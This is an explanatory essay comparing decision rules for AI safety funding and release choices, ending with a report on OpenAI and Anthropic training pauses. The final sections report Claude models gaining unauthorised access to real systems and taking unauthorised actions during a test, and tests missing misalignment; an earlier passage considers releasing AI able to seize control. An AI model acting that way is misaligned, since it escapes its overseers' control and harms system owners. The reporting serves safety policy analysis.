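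Hendrycks gives several kinds of evidence that the idea is influential. He cites Shulman and Bostrom's *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, which describes a compromise that gives 99.99% of resources to AI systems with a great capacity for well-being and leaves humans the rest. He also cites the Berkeley researcher Andrew Critch, who guesses that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because they think AI will be morally superior, and that another 5% accept it because they expect AI to be fitter to survive. Hendrycks also lists personal ties between Anthropic's leaders and effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources. For example, Amodei once shared a house with Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic.

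None of this shows that an AI company has accepted extra extinction risk for the sake of digital minds. Critch's percentages are one person's estimates, and living together is weak evidence that people share a moral theory. Hendrycks also cites Tom Davidson, a researcher who wrote that a human takeover might be worse than an AI takeover. But as AI Frontiers acknowledges, Davidson was comparing AI rule with rule by a single human, not with democracy. Hendrycks concedes that perhaps none of the people he names want humanity to die out. He worries about what they would do if they had to choose between guaranteeing human survival and a much better chance of an enormous, happy future.

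Defenders of effective altruism reply that the movement is almost obsessively worried about human extinction. They add that a misaligned AI would pursue its own arbitrary goals and have no reason to make anybody happy, so even someone who wanted a universe of blissful machines would have to solve alignment before building them. AI systems may also have no feelings, or mostly bad ones. One defender accuses Hendrycks of rejecting impartiality just because he dislikes its conclusions, as a slave owner could have done.

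Hendrycks's proposed alternative, eigenism, gives more weight to those more closely connected to us. Critics object that people often feel closer to their own sex or nation, so the theory might excuse prejudice. They also point out that an example in the theory's founding paper gives a family dog about three-quarters of the weight of all strangers from other cultures combined.

The reply about alignment is the strongest. Waiting a century to make sure AI is safe would lose only a tenth of a thousand-year horizon, and far less of a longer one. An impartial utilitarian who wants a future full of digital minds should therefore usually prefer to wait, as Bostrom argued in 2003, and shouldn't gamble on a 1% chance of reaching that future now.

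That answer fails if human control would permanently rule out such a future. Hendrycks imagines that voters decide to limit AI's power and keep people in charge of society. Utilitarians who saw this as a harmful lock-in might be tempted to release AI systems that could take control, because waiting would no longer bring about the future they wanted. In the numerical example, they would choose the 1% gamble over guaranteed human survival.

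## Decision rules for present AI safety choices

People who reject the 1% gamble on a future of digital minds can dispute the numbers behind it or choose by some rule other than expected value. But some of those rules leave many options unranked, and most depend on a threshold or a set of weights that someone has to choose arbitrarily.

### A standard and a procedure

Expected value can be a standard that defines the best choice or a procedure that people follow to choose. *Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022) takes this distinction from debates about utilitarianism. A utilitarian may believe the right act is the one that produces the most well-being, yet advise doctors never to lie to patients, because doctors who decided case by case would lie too often.

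The same can apply to AI. In the earlier release example, a disaster does 500 times as much harm as success does good. Suppose the true risk of disaster is 1%, but a team under commercial pressure estimates it at 0.1%. Release then looks worthwhile, at about +0.5, but its true expected value is about −4. A company that refused to release any system until it had passed a fixed safety test might therefore do better in expected value than one that calculated expected value each time, if the test was reliable.

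To defend a procedure in this way, we need evidence that it works. Mogensen and Thorstad point out that nobody has such evidence for decisions whose effects unfold over centuries, so they judge rules for long-term policy mainly by whether the reasons for them are convincing. In AI safety, some evidence does arrive quickly, since a company can find out within months that its tests missed dangerous behaviour.

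### Good enough in many futures

Robust satisficing means choosing an option that is good enough in as many plausible situations as possible. *What Makes A Good Decision?* (Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso, 2011) recommends it when people know too little to assign reliable probabilities, because searching for the best option may then be self-deception. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes helped turn the idea into a working method at RAND, an American research institute.

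Analysts who use the method run a computer model many times with different assumptions and look for the conditions that make each policy fail. They can then improve the policies and repeat the process. *Institutional Decision-Making Heuristics* gives the example of a flood wall, where early results might suggest a design that nobody had considered.

Mogensen and Thorstad describe a study in which Robalino and Lempert compared a carbon tax, subsidies for energy-saving technology, and both together. They chose 1,611 scenarios, each a different combination of uncertain values, such as how strongly energy costs affect economic growth. In each scenario they measured a policy's regret, or how much worse it did than the best policy for that scenario. The combined policy was the better choice if there was at least a moderate chance of severe climate damage and a moderate chance that the economy would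 depart from textbook assumptions.

A funder of AI safety could look for projects that would be useful whether advanced AI arrives in five years or fifty, and whether the main danger is the AI or the people who control it.

The method seems to bring back the probabilities it was meant to avoid. To say that a policy works in "most" futures, we have to count futures, and counting them equally looks like treating them as equally likely. Mogensen and Thorstad suggest a reply for people who use a range of probabilities. The probabilities in that range need not be rival guesses at one true probability, so weighting them equally doesn't mean calling them equally likely to be correct. But this doesn't help someone who counts possible futures, because exactly one of those will happen.

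The rule counts the scenarios in which each option is "good enough" rather than those in which it is best. Mogensen and Thorstad explain why with an analogy to elections, with scenarios as the voters. Suppose alignment research is best in 60% of scenarios and bednets are best in 40%. If two laboratories submit similar alignment proposals, each may be best in 30% of scenarios, so bednets win. If each scenario can instead "approve" every option that is good enough in it, splitting one proposal into two makes no difference.

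This solution works only if "good enough" is a fixed level. RAND's researchers usually define it by regret, so adding an option can change which of the others count as good enough. Mogensen and Thorstad also think regret is a poor measure of catastrophe, because an uninhabitable Earth would be a catastrophe even if nobody could have prevented it. The rule's main weakness is that someone has to choose the fixed level, and a small change in it can reverse the result.

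### Dividing the money between views

A funder who is unsure which moral or factual outlook is right can give each plausible one a share of the budget. Open Philanthropy has used this approach, which is called worldview diversification. One share might go to whatever does the most good this century, and another to whatever most improves the far future. This keeps the funder from committing the whole budget on the basis of a single argument, however many future lives it involves.

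Giving near-term and long-term priorities fixed shares of a budget can be wasteful. Suppose a funder spends $50 million a year on health, the near-term priority, and $50 million a year on AI safety, the long-term one. An epidemic makes health spending twice as effective this year as next, while the best AI safety researchers are free only next year. The funder would achieve more on both priorities by spending the whole $100 million on health this year and on AI safety next year.

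In Bostrom and Ord's moral parliament, each view gets seats in proportion to how plausible the decision-maker finds it, and imaginary delegates bargain and vote. But there is no agreed way to set the number of seats or decide what counts as a separate view. Longtermists may also object that a view with a 1% share gets only about 1% of the influence even if it is right that nearly everything of value is at stake, though critics of fanaticism would consider that an advantage.

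### Extra weight for bad outcomes

Risk-averse rules give bad outcomes more weight than their probabilities alone would. Rethink Priorities' work on the subject distinguishes two kinds of risk aversion. Wanting to avoid the worst states of the world can favour AI safety, because safety work reduces the chance of disaster. Wanting to avoid spending money that makes no difference usually counts against it, because a single grant will probably change nothing.

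In *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, Pettigrew (2022) argues that even the wish to avoid the worst can have an alarming result. He begins with a birdwatcher who can visit either a reserve where she will certainly see 49 new species or one where she has a 50% chance of seeing 100 and a 50% chance of seeing none. The gamble has the higher expected value, 50 against 49, but preferring the certain 49 seems reasonable.

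The philosopher Lara Buchak's theory of risk-weighted expected utility permits this preference. For each possible outcome, it gives less weight to the chance of doing at least that well. For a moderately risk-averse person, a chance of *p* might count as *p*¹·⁵, so 50% counts as 35% and 10% as about 3%. The weight taken from the better outcomes goes to the worse ones.

Pettigrew applies the theory to four possible futures. The last column is arithmetic from his assumptions:

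| Future | Value, in years of excellent life | Probability | Risk-averse weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 32 million |
| Somewhere in between | 10¹¹ | 99% | 98.5% |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1% | 1.5% |
| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 6.7 million |

The long happy future is 100 times as likely as the long miserable one, but the risk-averse rule gives it only about a fifth as much weight. Preventing extinction makes both more likely. Cutting the risk of extinction by one in 100,000 gains about a billion years of excellent life in expectation, but it does harm under the risk-averse rule, where the best option is a charity that works towards a painless end for humanity. Pettigrew doesn't say whether we should accept this conclusion or take it as a reason to reject longtermists' moral assumptions.

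Pettigrew's result is sensitive to the value he assigns to the most likely future. He uses 10¹¹, which equals a decade of excellent life for ten billion people. If the value equaled a little over seven decades of such life, the same risk-averse person would prefer to prevent extinction. An ordinary future that lasted even a thousand years could easily be worth that much, so the argument is strongest for people who think ordinary life is barely worth living.

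Pettigrew also considers decisions made on behalf of others. In his example, the leader of eight roped climbers must decide, without consulting them, whether to continue. They agree about the dangers and about the value of reaching the summit, but five would take the risk and three would not. He thinks she should turn back, because when a choice could seriously harm people, the views of the more cautious among them deserve extra weight. Buchak goes further and would assume that a person has the most cautious reasonable attitude to risk unless we know their actual one. Pettigrew rejects this because he thinks a one-in-a-million chance that somebody objects should not decide the matter.

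*Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction* replies that our choices affect which people will exist and what attitudes to risk they will have. Even if strong risk aversion were justified, it might be better to reduce the dangers facing future people than to end humanity early. This reply seems right wherever those dangers can be reduced. In Pettigrew's example, someone who could make the miserable future less likely without causing extinction would have no reason to choose extinction.

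### Limits on adding up small claims

All the rules so far allow small benefits to many people to outweigh a large benefit to one. Heikkinen (2022), in *Strong longtermism and the challenge from anti-aggregative moral views*, considers theories that limit this. On these theories, no number of cured headaches can justify letting someone die. Some versions still allow us to add up harms when they are similar in seriousness to the harm on the other side, as when weighing ten severe disabilities against one death.

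Heikkinen imagines a donor choosing whether to give $1 million to GiveDirectly or the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. GiveDirectly would transfer the cash to about a thousand very poor households, while the institute's AI research has a tiny chance of greatly benefiting an enormous number of future people. Each household has a strong claim because its benefit is certain, whereas each future person has only a minute chance of benefiting. Heikkinen thinks the most plausible theories that compare individuals' claims favour GiveDirectly.

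To support judging claims by people's prospects, he uses an example from Johann Frick. One vaccine gives each of a million children a 1% risk of death. Another will certainly kill 10,000 children, whom doctors can already identify by a gene, and save the rest. The expected number of deaths is 10,000 in both cases, but most people think the first vaccine is better because no child faces certain death.

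Heikkinen suggests that coming into existence may benefit a person less than escaping extreme poverty would. If so, preventing extinction resembles giving a moderate benefit to an enormous number of people. Under these theories, that does not take priority over relieving serious hardship.

The main weakness of such theories is how they treat probabilities. If guaranteed benefits always took priority over uncertain ones, we would have to let any number of unidentified people die to save one identified person. Frick avoids this by making the strongest claim only one part of what makes an act right, so Heikkinen assumes that the AI donation's advantage in expected value isn't overwhelming. Partly aggregative theories also have problems when people face the same choice repeatedly.

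Hendrycks (2026), in *Eigenism*, uses his connection-weighted theory to reject sacrificing present people for "a hypothetical headcount in the distant future".

Consent is another limit, since nobody can opt out of a catastrophe caused by a company's AI system. Häggström wants consent from a majority of the world's population. This limit applies more strongly to releasing a dangerous system than to funding research. Its weakness is that almost every large policy imposes risks on people who object, and delaying release may also lead to deaths. Pettigrew thinks governments may build nuclear power stations even though some reasonable people consider them too dangerous. Requiring everyone's consent would rule out both release and delay, and people not yet born cannot consent to either. Requiring public authorisation is more workable, but it doesn't settle how much risk the public should accept.

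### How the rules divide $100 million

Suppose a funder has $100 million to spend on alignment research, AI incident response (teams that detect and contain AI systems acting outside anyone's control) and global health. Spending it all on bednets would save 25,000 lives, at $4,000 per life.

The funder consults three imaginary advisers about the AI options. The optimist thinks $100 million of alignment research would cut the risk of existential catastrophe by three in a million. The moderate thinks it would cut the risk by one in a million, which is Greaves and MacAskill's rate. The critic thinks it would raise the risk by one in a million. All three expect incident response to save 10,000 lives in smaller accidents and to cut the risk of existential catastrophe. The optimist puts that cut at 0.3 in a million, the moderate at 0.2 and the critic at 0.1.

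The next table gives the lives saved according to the optimist, the moderate and the critic, in that order. The last column uses the restricted estimate of 10¹⁴ future lives:

| Option | 100 years | 1,000 years | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | 30,000 / 10,000 / −10,000 | 300,000 / 100,000 / −100,000 | 300 million / 100 million / −100 million |
| Incident response | 13,000 / 12,000 / 11,000 | 40,000 / 30,000 / 20,000 | 30 million / 20 million / 10 million |
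| Global health | 25,000 | 25,000 | 25,000 |

For the rules that need probabilities, assume that each adviser is equally likely to be right. Robust satisficing here means choosing whatever saves at least 20,000 lives according to the most advisers. The risk-averse rules use the exponent of 1.5, with no future worse than extinction. A dagger marks a verdict that depends on invented inputs:

| Rule | 100 years | 1,000 years | No limit |
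|---|---|---|---|
| Highest expected value | Global health † | Alignment † | Alignment † |
| Robust satisficing | Global health † | Global health or incident response † | Global health or incident response † |
| Equal shares for the advisers' favourites | ⅔ global health, ⅓ alignment † | ⅔ alignment, ⅓ global health † | ⅔ alignment, ⅓ incident response † |
| Risk aversion about the state of the world | Global health † | Alignment † | Alignment † |
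| Risk aversion about the difference made | Global health † | Global health † | Global health † |
| Strongest individual claim first | Global health | Global health | Global health |

The last row has no daggers because it would hold even with very large errors in the AI estimates. If a bednet costs $5 and protects two people, it has about a 1 in 1,600 chance of saving each of them. On the moderate's estimate, alignment research has a 1 in a million chance of saving each person. The size of the future population doesn't affect this comparison. But on Frick's milder view, totals matter too, and with no limit the moderate's total for alignment is 4,000 times the total for bednets, so a funder who holds that view might still choose alignment.

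The other verdicts are much less secure. If the critic expected five times as much harm, expected-value reasoning would rule out alignment research at every horizon and select incident response at the two longer ones. If robust satisficing used a threshold of 30,000 lives instead of 20,000, it would select alignment research at the 100-year horizon, because only the optimist's estimate for alignment would meet the threshold, even though the critic thinks the research would lead to more deaths.

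Extending the horizon from 100 to 1,000 years changes four of the six verdicts, but going from 1,000 years to no limit changes only one. For this funder, the choice of rule matters at least as much as the choice between a 1,000-year horizon and an unlimited one. Incident response never has the highest expected value, but rules that spread bets or seek acceptable results include it because all three advisers think it helps.

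### Safety limits for a million years

Governments have made rules that cover far more than a thousand years without adding up all the effects. The US Environmental Protection Agency's standard for Yucca Mountain, a proposed nuclear-waste site in Nevada, limits the radiation dose to a hypothetical person living nearby. For the first 10,000 years after the site closes, the limit is 15 millirem a year, about a twentieth of the average American's dose from natural sources. After that, the limit is 100 millirem a year until a million years after closure.

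The US Environmental Protection Agency originally planned to apply its radiation standard for the Yucca Mountain nuclear waste repository for only 10,000 years. A federal appeals court overturned that cut-off in 2004 because Congress had told the agency to follow the National Academy of Sciences. The academy's experts had found that the highest doses might come much later. A thousand-year cut-off for AI decisions would have the same fault if the worst effects came in the year 4000.

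The standard deals with uncertainty by limiting what analysts must estimate. They calculate an expected value by averaging the projected doses across possible geological conditions, but they don't multiply it by the number of people who might ever live. They may ignore events with less than a one in 100 million chance of happening each year. They must also assume that society, technology and human biology stay as they are now, so they don't have to forecast civilisation over a million years.

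An AI rule equivalent to the safety standard for the Yucca Mountain nuclear waste repository would set a maximum yearly chance of catastrophe. It would protect later generations without letting their numbers dominate every decision. But engineers can test rock and measure how fast metal containers corrode, while AI forecasters have nothing similar to measure. The nuclear calculation is manageable because it assumes that technology stays the same. In an AI rule, that assumption would exclude the danger the rule was meant to control. The repository has never opened, so nobody has tested the standard in operation.

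### What AI companies said when they paused

AI companies also use limits, though theirs usually concern what a system can do. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework includes a rating system for risks, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI reveals upcoming Astra model may possess 'critical' hacking capabilities* (2026). For cybersecurity, a model reaches the "Critical" level if, with the right tools and access, it can find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. In September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was the first model it had placed at that level, and that the model needed stronger safeguards during development and before release.

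OpenAI had begun to act before it was sure that critical cyber capabilities were present. On 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it said that it could not rule them out and was publishing the finding because it thought transparency was important. This puts the burden of proof on those who claim a system is safe. It resembles the nuclear standard more than an expected-value calculation, since OpenAI did not first have to estimate how likely a disaster was or how many people it would harm.

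Eleven days later, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the company had interrupted some of its work after the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) said that the attack, the evidence about Astra and rapid progress in the company's own research had made it more urgent to improve monitoring, alignment and containment throughout training.

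Anthropic gave similar reasons in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), which describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The models were running without cyber safeguards for evaluation, and a mistake in another company's test environment let them reach the internet. In a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 had permission to use the internet but took a series of unauthorised actions there.

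Nolan (2026) reports that Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks. OODA Loop specifies that the company paused outside cyber evaluations and its riskier environments for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Most of that training has resumed, but some environments must wait for manual review or better monitoring. Anthropic told Axios (*Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026) that it needed time to add real-time monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes, the isolated systems in which it runs models.

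Both companies have also withheld models. Gizmodo reports that Anthropic decided in April not to release its Mythos model publicly because of cybersecurity concerns, and that it moved around 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, a later model than the one it rated Critical, because of the authorisation problems described earlier.

These stated reasons concern what models can do now, what they have already done, and whether safeguards are ready. None includes a calculation over centuries. Some employees may care about the far future, but the companies could defend each of these decisions to someone who considered only the next few years.

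One practical advantage of capability limits is that outsiders can check at least some of the evidence. They are less useful for deciding how long to delay, because they don't account for the benefits people lose while they wait. Even the safeguards that allow a release have drawbacks. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that Astra's safeguards may slow or stop legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity.

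The limits also depend on tests that can miss misaligned behaviour. In a September assessment of its incidents, Anthropic admitted its checks before release had not revealed such severe misalignment. It has added tests for the behaviour it missed, but says finding the most worrying behaviour before release remains difficult. It therefore wants alignment and security to improve faster than capabilities, and gives this as one reason for supporting a coordinated slowdown.
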